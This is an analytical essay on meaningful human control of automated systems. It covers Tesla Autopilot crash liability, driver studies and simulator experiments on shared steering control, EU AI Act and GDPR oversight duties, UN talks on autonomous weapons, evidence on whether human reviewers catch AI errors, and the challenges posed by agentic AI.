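In April 2019, a man driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot on bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 100 km/h and hit a parked vehicle, killing a 22-year-old woman and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation, plus $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. These details come from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by the American site Electrek.

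Tesla has asked a federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect in the car, as Curley (2026) reported in November in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*. The woman's estate and her boyfriend reply that the jury heard enough evidence that Autopilot's safety had been misrepresented to the driver and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the award, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce them to about $129 million.

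An association of manufacturers has objected that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving, as Kang (2026) reported in *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*. On the Delft account, however, carmakers should try to prevent some of it. If a company can predict that drivers will look away from the road when the car steers itself, it has to design for their inattention. This doesn't excuse a driver who reaches for his phone at 100 km/h, because both he and the company could have done something to prevent the crash.

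A percentage of legal responsibility is still a poor measure of control. Tracing requires an individual who both understood the danger and had the power to act, but a court can make a company pay even if nobody there meets both conditions. A change in the law can also reduce what a company owes without changing anyone's ability to prevent a crash. A Florida Senate bill that stalled in committee in March 2026 would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems. If it had passed, Tesla might have owed less for an identical crash.

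### Mapping the people who could act

Calvert's 2025 framework is a more direct way to examine control and is intended for any autonomous system. It produces a map of the people who can influence the system, not a score. An analyst first sorts them by how directly they influence it. The technology and its user are at the centre, sometimes with a remote supervisor. Around them are the designers and manufacturers, the people who train users, and the physical surroundings, including other road users. Government, regulators and society are furthest away.

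The analyst then works out what each of them can do, whether they have the knowledge and ability to do it, and what happens if they fail. In the 2016 crash, the driver could have braked but may not have known he would need to. Tesla could have changed the software, and a regulator could have required better driver monitoring. The map would also show that there was no adequate backup when the driver didn't respond.

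Calvert distinguishes two ways control can improve over time. *Explicit distal updating* is a deliberate change from outside, such as new software or compulsory training. *Implicit proximal updating* is what the user or the machine learns through experience. He expects experienced users to become better at exerting control. Some probably do, but a driver whose car has handled the same road perfectly for a year may instead conclude that she can read her messages there. Experience should count as improving control only if somebody has tested its effect.

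The framework is more useful for tracing than for tracking. Calvert writes that how a system responds to human reasons depends largely on its technical design, which is outside the scope of his paper. He also describes an earlier model, published with colleagues in 2024, that numerically scores tracing in automated driving. The model identifies the parts of the driving system and evaluates how far each person involved can exert meaningful control.

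Averaging the parts of a score of this kind can conceal a weakness in one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver scores 1 for power to stop the car and 0.2 for understanding it, while an engineer scores 0.2 for power and 1 for understanding. Each averages 0.6, which may look acceptable, but neither has enough of both. Using each person's lower number would give a better warning of this.

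### What Tesla drivers reported

Mapping who has power doesn't show how people experience a system. *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff et al., 2024) analysed 99 usable interviews, out of 103, with people who used Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta, another Level 2 system. A program found passages in the transcripts where words about a driving task, such as "brake", occurred near words about safety or trust, such as "comfort". The researchers read these passages and judged whether the car had done what the driver wanted and how the driver felt about it.

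The table adds up their results for accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping in lane. It counts passages, so one driver may appear several times.

| Driver's feeling | Car tracked the driver's reasons | Car did not track them |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers described feeling unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted. But the car also failed to track drivers' reasons in 13 of the 54 "safe" passages (24%). One driver kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Another braked manually when the car approached a stop sign too fast. These drivers felt safe partly because they were confident they could correct the car.

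The figures probably overstate how closely feelings and tracking are related, because the researchers often judged both from the same few sentences. For example, a driver's complaint that the car brakes too late and feels dangerous is evidence of both a tracking failure and feeling unsafe. An independent record of what the car did would help, and Suryana and colleagues recommend using vehicle data in future work.

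Some of the classifications are also debatable. One driver said the car moved into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be faster ten seconds later. The researchers counted this as a failure to track the driver's reasons because the car hadn't done what the driver expected, even though the move served the driver's more distal aim of making faster progress. The study therefore mostly measures whether a car meets its driver's expectations about particular manoeuvres, which is only part of the tracking condition.

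*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) recruited its interviewees through Tesla forums and social media, mainly in North America, so they may also have liked their cars more than most drivers would. It didn't include the cyclists and pedestrians around these cars, who might have felt less safe than the people inside.

### Two ways to share a steering wheel

George and colleagues designed their simulator experiment to compare what drivers felt with what they did. The participants were 24 licensed drivers aged 23 to 36, mostly students and researchers at Delft. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back against their hands.

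The experiment compared two ways of dividing control. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation both turn the wheel, and the driver can feel the automation's force through it. In *traded control*, the automation stops steering when the driver applies more than a small turning force (0.2 newton metres). It gradually takes over again after the driver's force has stayed below that level for more than a second.

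Participants drove 1.4 km along a country road, which took about 103 seconds. The car's speed was fixed at 50 km/h, and they couldn't use the accelerator or brakes. They repeatedly had to move into the opposite lane to overtake slower traffic. After some practice, each participant completed one manual drive and eight automated drives, four in each mode, in random order. On every automated drive, the car steered into the path of a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect him. Participants had been told beforehand that the automation might make such mistakes and that they had to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

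The researchers made eight predictions about how behaviour would differ between the two modes, and the data supported four. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the results varied.

| Measure | Prediction for shared control | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction time after the failure | Shorter | Shorter by 1.33 |
| Greatest force the driver applied to the wheel | Lower | Lower by 0.57 |
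| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer | Longer by 0.35 |
| Number of takeovers | More | More by 1.37 |
| Driver and automation steering against each other | Less | No clear difference |
| Rate of steering reversals | Lower | No clear difference |
| Jerkiness of the car's movement | Less | No clear difference |
| Deviation from the automation's planned path | More | No clear difference |

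*Time to collision* is how long two vehicles would take to collide if they kept the same speed and direction, so a longer time means a less dangerous encounter. This measure probably provides the best evidence that shared control was safer in the experiment, although the difference was fairly small.

The difference in takeovers means less than it seems to, because the researchers had to define a takeover differently in each mode. They counted a takeover in traded control when the driver's force switched the automation off, and in shared control when the driver and the automation began to steer against each other. They also used different signals to detect the driver's first reaction to a failure, which might explain part of the difference in reaction times.

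### Where feeling and behaviour came apart

After each automated drive, participants scored seven statements from 1 to 10. The statements covered whether they had enough control, understood the car, were working together with it, felt responsible, felt safe and trusted the car, and whether it understood them. Shared control received higher scores for control, understanding the car, working together, safety and trust. The researchers call these differences exploratory because they hadn't predicted them and didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

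Of 15 predictions about how these scores would relate to behaviour, the data supported only one, that less conflict in steering would go with feeling more understood by the car. Contrary to another prediction, participants who reacted more slowly to the failure tended to feel more in control, and this relationship was also statistically significant. If the effect is real, designing cars to make drivers feel in control might result in slower reactions.

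The evidence for this is weaker, however. Its p-value was 0.014, meaning that if there were no real effect, a relationship this strong would appear by chance in about 1.4% of experiments. But with 15 independent tests, the chance of at least one such result would be about 19%. For the result about feeling understood, which had a p-value of 0.001, the corresponding chance is only about 1.5%.

One possible explanation is complacency: people who feel in control may relax and react late. George and colleagues think their comparison of the two modes contradicts this, because participants using shared control felt more in control and also reacted faster. But the analysis that found the surprising relationship had already adjusted for which mode people were using. Some invented numbers show how both results could be true:

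| Mode | Reaction time | Score for control |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 0.6 seconds | 7 |
| Shared | 1.0 seconds | 8 |
| Traded | 1.6 seconds | 5 |
| Traded | 2.0 seconds | 6 |

In this experiment, drivers react faster under shared control than under traded control, and shared control feels better, but within each mode slower reactions go with higher scores. Complacency could still explain this, but George and colleagues suggest that drivers who react late have to make a larger correction, which may feel like more control. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

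Participants' ratings of their own responsibility followed a different pattern from felt control and behaviour. The ratings were high in both modes, and neither the number of takeovers nor the car's deviation from its planned path predicted them. Written answers suggest that participants' sense of responsibility depended a lot on how they understood their role. One participant knew they were responsible even when they weren't actively steering. Another felt less responsible when shared control seemed to force them into a movement, as did a third after letting go of the wheel in traded control. Some felt more responsible because they didn't trust the car.

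This is a good reason not to treat a feeling of responsibility as evidence that blame would be fair. Someone can feel responsible for a crash that nobody in her position could have prevented, and a driver who feels that the car is in charge may still have had plenty of time to brake.

### From the simulator to the road

Participants in the experiment faced eight failures in about 14 minutes of driving and had been warned beforehand. A driver on a real road may supervise a car for months before it makes a dangerous mistake. The experiment therefore can't show how well people notice a failure after a long period without one, which is the hardest part of supervising a Level 2 car. Participants also knew that nobody could get hurt, and they couldn't brake, which many drivers would do if their car headed for a motorcyclist.

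George and colleagues present the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about drivers. With only 24 participants, they could easily have missed real effects, so the 14 unsupported predictions aren't necessarily wrong. Their two modes were also deliberately simple. For example, the traded control had no warning sound when drivers needed to take over, and adding one might change the comparison.

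It is even less clear how the results would apply to other kinds of AI. A driver can feel through the steering wheel when the automation is steering in a different direction. A recruiter who reads a list of scores has no comparable signal, and may not realise that the software has rejected someone she would have chosen. We can therefore learn little about hiring from the finding about steering forces. The method could still be useful, because a company could ask recruiters how much control they feel they have and separately test how many of the software's mistakes they catch.

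### Scoring a manoeuvre by people's reasons

Drivers' feelings and reactions can't establish whether a car responds properly to other people's reasons. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, tried to measure this with a simulation based on a real incident. A Tesla stayed behind a slow cyclist on a road where solid lines prohibited overtaking, while a human driver ahead overtook illegally.

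The simulation includes three people, each with one reason. A policymaker wants the car to obey the lane rules, the driver wants to save time, and the cyclist wants to be safe and comfortable. The cyclist rides at 5 km/h, and there is no oncoming traffic. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind. Each option T receives a score:

S(T) = B × (w₁S₁(T) + w₂S₂(T) + w₃S₃(T))

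S₁, S₂ and S₃ measure how well the option satisfies the policymaker, the driver and the cyclist, from 0 to 1. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ represent how much each person counts, and add up to 1. B is a balance factor that equals 1 if everyone counts equally and falls to 0 if somebody doesn't count at all.

With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. Staying behind can make the cyclist uncomfortable if the car follows closely for a long time. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) reports a related simulation in which a car that stayed behind took 35 seconds to reach its goal. When the car could replan after the scores fell, it overtook the cyclist and took 18 seconds, but briefly broke the lane rule.

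These results show that obeying the traffic rules can conflict with other relevant reasons, but they don't establish that the car ought to overtake. Suryana and colleagues stress that they don't endorse breaking the law. Their results also depend on how they converted the reasons into numbers. At any given moment, being one metre on the wrong side of the road lowers the policymaker's score from 1 to 0.82, and waiting one second beyond the driver's limit of patience lowers the driver's score by the same amount. Ten seconds beyond that limit, the driver's score is 0.14, whereas the policymaker's score is still 0.50 when the car is 3.5 metres on the wrong side. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that the police might treat compliance as all or nothing, in which case crossing the line would score 0.

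The weights can also change which option wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that overtaking scores 0.8 with the policymaker, 0.9 with the driver and 0.7 with the cyclist, while staying behind scores 1, 0.3 and 0.5. With equal weights, overtaking wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If the policymaker's weight rises to 0.7 and the other two share the rest equally, staying behind wins by 0.82 to 0.80, before multiplying by B.

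Suryana and colleagues introduced B to discourage designers from ignoring anyone. But B depends only on the weights, so for a given set of weights it multiplies every option's score by the same number and can't change which option wins unless a weight is exactly zero. In the second case, the formula gives a B of about 0.25, which reduces both scores to about 0.20, and staying behind still scores slightly higher. An auditor could use B to detect very unequal weights, but it can't protect a cyclist whose weight is 0.01. To protect the cyclist, designers could require every option to reach a minimum score with each person before they compare the totals.

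No real cyclists, drivers or policymakers judged the four options, so the scores measure agreement with the researchers' model of these people. A useful next step would be to show cyclists the four manoeuvres and ask which they would accept. If they rejected the smallest gap, the researchers would know that the cyclist's formula or the weights were wrong.

*CARE-Drive* (2026) uses the same situation to test vision-language models, AI systems that take images and text as input. The researchers write human reasons into the model's instructions, vary the circumstances and examine whether its decisions respond to those reasons. This comes closer to testing the tracking condition than checking a single decision does, because a car might make the right decision once for the wrong reason. But it's easier to respond to a reason in written instructions than to notice a reason to brake on the road,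 such as the lorry that the car didn't recognise in 2016.

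## Can human overseers do what the rules ask of them?

Under European law, people who review software recommendations about jobs, loans and benefits have a role similar to that of a driver supervising a Level 2 car. The driver can see the road, but many reviewers see only a file and a score. Whether reviewers can do this job is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tested some of it.

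### Five duties in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, classes some uses as high-risk, including hiring and credit scoring. Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, marks no changes to the article from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act. But the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

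Article 14 lists five things the overseer must be able to do. The examples in this table are invented, and the last column relates each duty to the Delft conditions.

| The overseer must be able to | Example from a recruitment office | Condition it serves |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | She knows that it gives people who stammer scores that are too low | Tracing; the monitoring also serves tracking |
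| (b) Stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output | She knows that seeing a score makes her likely to agree with it | Tracing, in part |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | She knows that a score of 70 isn't a 70% chance of doing well in the job | Tracing |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all | She invites an applicant whom the software rejected | Tracking |
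| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | She halts the screening when it starts rejecting everyone from one town | Tracking |

The duty about automation bias is limited, because it requires the company that supplies the system only to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency, and a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. The duty to allow overriding is also limited, because an overseer may have an override button but no time to decide when to press it. Article 26 of the Act partly makes up for these limits by requiring the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

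None of the five duties covers the second half of tracing, which is that the overseer understands others may rightly hold her responsible. The duties also don't specify whose reasons she should act on, although the aim of oversight under Article 14 is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights.

Another rule does not directly serve either condition. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This can make mistakes rarer, but two people looking at the same poor photograph have no more access to the relevant facts than one person does. National or EU law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities from the rule if the check is considered disproportionate.

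### Decisions based solely on a machine

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

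The right to express a point of view serves tracking more directly than anything in Article 14, because an applicant, like the patient with the high opioid score, may be the only person who knows why her record looks the way it does.

A company might try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk sign each one. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in 2018 with guidelines that require more than a token review, by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. The legal effect of a clerk's sign-off therefore depends partly on how much clerks defer to scores in practice.

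### What remains in the weapons text

*Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the United Nations' group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Diplomats now use this phrase instead of "meaningful human control", which their talks made famous. Some of the draft's measures resemble those in Article 14, such as understandable interfaces, training in the weapon's limits and steps to reduce automation bias.

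Other measures burden the operator less. Under the draft, states should restrict the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks the weapon can carry out by itself. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement. These limits support tracking in advance by keeping the weapon out of situations where nobody could respond to a new reason in time.

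By August 2026 the draft also required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) saw these requirements as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The experts adopted their final report in early September without these requirements. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on weakening the text, which also lost its references to design, development and ethical considerations.

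The report still says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. When its chair presented it, he added that people must be able to understand a weapon's use and expected effects, according to an unofficial transcript of the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. This keeps much of the tracing condition but drops the properties that would help a commander meet it. States also interpret the remaining text differently. Russia wanted each state to choose its own forms of control, and Türkiye said, in another United Nations transcript, that the text doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

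The conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Around 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Reuters report in The Express Tribune, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026). The talks have not yet produced a binding standard of human control for weapon designers to meet.

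### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

The largest recent experiment on this comes from the European Commission's research centre. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair. The researchers then discussed the results with some participants and with experts on fair AI.

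Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. They overrode it in the other 45%, so they weren't simply obeying the machine. But at those rates, they would have rejected about 45 of 100 discriminatory recommendations and about 45 of 100 fair ones. In terms of the tracking condition, their overrides didn't respond to the relevant fact, whether the advice was discriminatory.

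It may be unfair to expect an overseer who sees one case at a time to notice bias. A recommendation to hire a man instead of a woman with similar qualifications isn't evidence of bias by itself. The bias appears only when somebody compares hundreds of recommendations. Participants who used the fair system showed less gender bias, but their bias about nationality didn't fall. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

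The study also bears on *selective overriding*, in which people accept the advice they like and examine only the rest. Participants tended to endorse suggestions that matched their own leanings, but their choices reflected their preferences about as much with the AI as without it. Selective overriding could still undermine human review as a safeguard. Suppose a loan officer who distrusts foreign applicants accepts the software's rejections of foreigners without checking them, but carefully rechecks its approvals. She will look conscientious on record because she often departs from the software, even though her corrections make the outcome less fair.

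A smaller experiment at the University of Washington gives a better idea of how far biased advice can move people. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and details such as names signalled their race. Participants chose first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations, which the researchers simulated to control the amount of bias. The experiment, reported in Wilson and colleagues' *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), had 528 participants. Without AI or with neutral recommendations, they chose candidates from the different racial groups at about equal rates. When the recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases.

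Because the four candidates were equally good, participants had no strong reason to reject any recommendation. This is Kozlovski's problem of reasons that don't single out one best option, and here the software's bias influenced the choice those reasons left open. The result might not hold for an obviously unsuitable candidate, but employers often choose among similar applicants. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations, a useful reduction that still left most of the bias in place.

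Expertise helps more, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the inexperienced and the very experienced radiologists both classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the figure dropped to about 20% for the inexperienced and 46% for the very experienced. A hospital that relied on its most experienced radiologists to catch such errors would still miss more than half of them.

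Explanations are another popular remedy. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds. This casts doubt on the duties to understand a system and interpret its output, if they are meant to help people reject bad advice.

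The same article gives cases where oversight works. People have taken over from automated cars heading into danger, child welfare experts in the UK have corrected mistaken advice, and millions of users have spotted chatbots' factual errors. In the first two cases, the overseers probably had their own evidence, such as a view of the road or knowledge of the family. If that is why they succeeded, a reviewer who sees only the software's inputs is in a much worse position.

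Overseers may also miss mistakes because good software rarely makes them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in simulated pictures of luggage (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005). People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. These figures may not carry over to reading applications, which is a different task from searching pictures. But studies of driving have found that people who watch reliable machines also become less attentive, and the same probably happens in office work.

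### Four hundred cases a day

Even an attentive reviewer can have too much work to do what the rules require. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benefits office has one person check 400 automated decisions in an eight-hour day. She has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. If 2% of the decisions are wrong, eight errors reach her every day. If she catches half, four get through, or about 1,000 in a year of 250 working days.

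This assumes that she never reverses a correct decision. If she reverses just 1% of the 392 correct decisions, she adds about four new errors, and the office ends the day with eight wrong decisions, as many as it would have had without her.

The office could change the arrangement in several ways. The table keeps the 1% rate of mistaken reversals throughout.

| Arrangement (invented numbers) | Staff hours | Errors missed | Right decisions reversed | Total wrong |
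|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| One reviewer checks all 400 | 8 | 4 | 3.9 | 7.9 |
| Two reviewers check all 400 separately, and either can reverse a decision | 16 | 2 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| The reviewer judges each file before she sees the software's decision, and catches 6 errors | 12 | 2 | 3.9 | 5.9 |
| The reviewer checks 80 flagged cases that contain 6 of the errors, and catches 5 | 8 | 3 | 0.7 | 3.7 |
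| The reviewer checks 80 cases chosen at random, just as carefully | 8 | 6.7 | 0.8 | 7.5 |

A second reviewer catches two more errors but increases the total number of mistakes, because two people also make twice as many mistaken reversals. Adding the reviewer would still make sense if the errors caught did much more harm than the mistaken reversals. With facial recognition, for example, acting on a false match may put an innocent person in jail, so it makes sense to let either reviewer block a match, even if they sometimes block a true one.

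Flagging gives the best result here because the reviewer has six minutes for each case instead of 72 seconds and handles fewer cases that were already right. But the 80 flagged cases have to include at least five of the eight errors, or she will miss more than she did when she checked every case. The software won't flag errors it makes with high confidence, so the office should also check some of the other 320 cases.

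The most important number in this example is the share of errors she catches, and most offices wouldn't know it. An office could estimate it by adding cases with known errors to her pile and removing them afterwards. Adding twenty a day would reduce her time per case from 72 to about 69 seconds. If she caught 50 of the 100 planted errors in a week, her true catch rate for such errors would probably be between 40% and 60%. The planted cases would also raise the share of wrong decisions she sees from 2% to nearly 7%, which might keep her more alert. The office would learn little about kinds of error that nobody had thought to plant.

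### Does a reviewer make a bad system acceptable?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He says the evidence suggests people mostly can't do the oversight these policies require, so the policies don't provide the protection they are meant to provide. He argues that they also legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer objections to a tool by pointing to the official who has the final word, and if the tool fails, it can blame that official, who becomes a moral crumple zone.

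The two parts of this argument need different evidence. Experiments on reviewers support the first, at least for tasks like those tested. The second depends on what agencies would have done without a reviewer. If an agency would have bought the same tool anyway, the reviewer didn't legitimise it, although her presence may still have kept people from objecting. The Dutch childcare benefits case fits Green's description, since officials examined the high-scoring applications by hand, but one case can't show how often this happens.

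The false reassurance comes partly from how people view oversight, not only from what agencies intend. Johannes Walter, an economist who has studied oversight, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is overseeing it.

One reply to Green is that oversight has purposes other than catching errors. *Better together*, an article on fairness under the AI Act, connects oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with discrimination. A woman who has lost her benefits may reasonably want to talk to someone who can understand her situation and explain the decision. An official who is bad at spotting errors in a pile of 400 might be good at this. But this reply only supports oversight by someone applicants can reach, which excludes a reviewer who never meets them.

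Green's alternative is *institutional* oversight. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, an agency would have to justify and evaluate the system it wants to use, then submit the proposal for democratic review and approval. This moves the decision to a point where people have time and can still refuse. It is also better suited to detecting discrimination, because a reviewing body can examine thousands of decisions at once. However, a committee can also approve systems without proper scrutiny, especially if it depends on the agency for its information. It also can't respond to a new fact about one applicant that emerges while their case is being decided.

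Green's argument therefore justifies shifting the burden of proof, but not removing the reviewer. Walter (2023) proposed the clearest version of this shift, that organisations should rely on human overseers only when there is proof that they effectively prevent harm in that particular case. He also complained that the AI Act didn't consider human error in oversight. That is too harsh, since Article 14 mentions automation bias. However, the article doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure how many errors an overseer catches.

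### Meeting the duties, or not deploying

Interface design can provide most of what overseers need for two of their five duties, interpreting the output and stopping the system. A screen can explain what a score means and show how often similar scores were wrong. A stop button needs to put the system in a safe state, such as holding all pending rejections until someone has looked at them. Designers can also let overseers override the system, and should make overriding no more work than agreeing.

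How well people use that power depends on staffing and training. The reviewer needs enough time, evidence beyond the software's own inputs, and a manager who doesn't penalise her for slowing things down. To understand the system's limits, she needs practice on cases where it failed, then a test on new ones. Reading about the limits probably isn't enough, since explanations helped little in the experiment.

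Automation bias needs both, and its solution is the least certain. Having people judge a case before they see the software's answer is sensible, because they can't defer to an answer they haven't seen. They may still change their minds too readily afterwards, so the office has to measure the result. When bias shows only across many cases, somebody has to audit the decisions as a whole and correct the software, since a better reviewer is the wrong remedy.

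All this can cost more than the software saves. Spending six minutes on each of the 400 daily cases would take 40 hours of work a day, or five full-time reviewers. If five people could make the decisions alone in that time, the office would have little reason to buy the software unless they and the software together made fewer mistakes.

Poor oversight alone doesn't show that people would be better off without the system. If officials working unaided got 5% of the 400 cases wrong, they would make 20 errors a day, while the software without review would make eight. An office that rejected the software because its reviewer caught only half of those eight would end up with 20 errors a day instead of four. It should compare the results of each whole arrangement, including the old one, and check separately which groups are badly served under each.

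The case against deployment is strongest when a wrong decision does serious damage before anyone can reverse it, and tests show that overseers don't catch enough errors in the time they have. An office that hasn't run such tests isn't ready to deploy, because it can't know whether its overseers catch enough errors. The law is stricter for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires that people can *effectively* oversee them, so on a literal reading a company couldn't lawfully sell a system that nobody can effectively oversee, even if it made fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced.

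## What becomes harder when AI systems learn and act on their own?

A benefits official who reviews an automated decision can stop it before it takes effect. Agentic AI gives people fewer such chances to intervene, because it uses tools such as email and bank transfers to carry out multi-step tasks, and nobody directs most of the steps.

Suppose a small building firm has 600 unpaid invoices because its bookkeeper has been ill. The office manager tells an AI agent to clear the backlog. The agent can read the firm's email and accounts, write to suppliers and pay invoices of up to €2,000. This hypothetical case helps show where tracking and tracing become harder.

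### Learning after the tests

In January the manager tests the agent with 50 false invoices, and it catches 48. During the spring she often tells it not to ask suppliers she knows for proof of delivery. The agent generalizes too far from these corrections, and by June it no longer asks any supplier for proof. It would now catch only 35 of the 50.

Tracking suffers because the agent no longer responds to the fact that some goods never arrived. Tracing suffers because the manager's understanding was correct in January but has since gone out of date without her noticing. An agent that doesn't learn on the job can cause the same problem if its supplier replaces the underlying model overnight. The manager therefore has to repeat her test regularly, even when she doesn't remember changing anything.

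Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, distinguishes three causes of unintended consequences: designers take too little care, they lack knowledge that nobody could reasonably have had, or the outcome depends on things that haven't happened yet. More careful design mainly helps with the first. The agent's behaviour in June depended on what the manager told it in April, so no test of the January version could have revealed it. Testing how the agent generalises from corrections might still have given a warning.

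### Opacity and the limits of explanation

The manager's test measures how often the agent catches false invoices, but not which features of an invoice it responds to. The agent may be recognising familiar letterheads, much as the wolf classifier recognised snow. If so, it will reject an invoice from an honest supplier who has redesigned her letterhead. Opacity makes tracking harder because nobody can verify which facts the system responds to, and it makes tracing harder because the people in charge can't fully understand what the system can do.

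Liu and Xu argue that interpretability is the basis of meaningful human control because people can intervene effectively only if they understand how an AI system reaches its decisions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that explainability is neither sufficient nor necessary for closing responsibility gaps. They warn against "technical solutionism", the belief that better AI techniques alone can fix a problem that is also psychological, social and political.

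They are clearly right that explanations aren't enough. The agent could attach an accurate explanation to each of its 600 payments, but that wouldn't help if the manager had no time to read them or the owner praised her only for clearing the backlog.

The claim that explanations aren't necessary is harder to assess. It relies on cases like the commander who deployed a system he knew to be unpredictable, but he is to blame only if taking that risk was unreasonable. Suppose the agent makes fewer mistakes than the bookkeeper did, the manager has tested it properly, and it then pays a fraudster for reasons nobody can reconstruct. The manager wasn't reckless, but the developers may have ignored a known fault, or it may be that nobody could have prevented the mistake. Without an explanation, an investigator may be unable to tell which. So although we can sometimes assign blame without an explanation,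 in some cases we need one to establish whether anyone is to blame.

It also matters which gap needs closing. If a supplier asks why the firm rejected his invoice, the manager can examine it again and give her own reasons for paying or refusing. That settles what should happen now without an explanation from the software. But she still can't tell him why the software rejected the invoice in March, so part of the gap in moral accountability remains.

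For tracking, tests can often replace explanations. The manager can change only the letterhead on an invoice and see whether the agent's response changes. Liu and Xu's argument therefore seems too strong. Knowing how a system behaves is often enough to intervene, just as a driver can brake without knowing why her car swerved. But tests reveal only the shortcuts somebody thought to look for, and an explanation might reveal others.

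### Too fast to check

A clerk might process 40 invoices a day. The agent takes ten seconds per invoice and finishes all 600 in 100 minutes. Suppose both wrongly pay 3% of them. The clerk makes about one wrong payment on the first day, and a complaint may lead someone to correct the cause. The agent is just as accurate, but it makes 18 wrong payments in those 100 minutes, 15 times as many as the clerk makes in a day, before anyone can react.

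Speed weakens tracking because people can't bring in a new reason in time. It also weakens tracing because the responsible person can't act on her responsibility. If the manager tried to check all 600 payments, she would face the same limits as other human reviewers.

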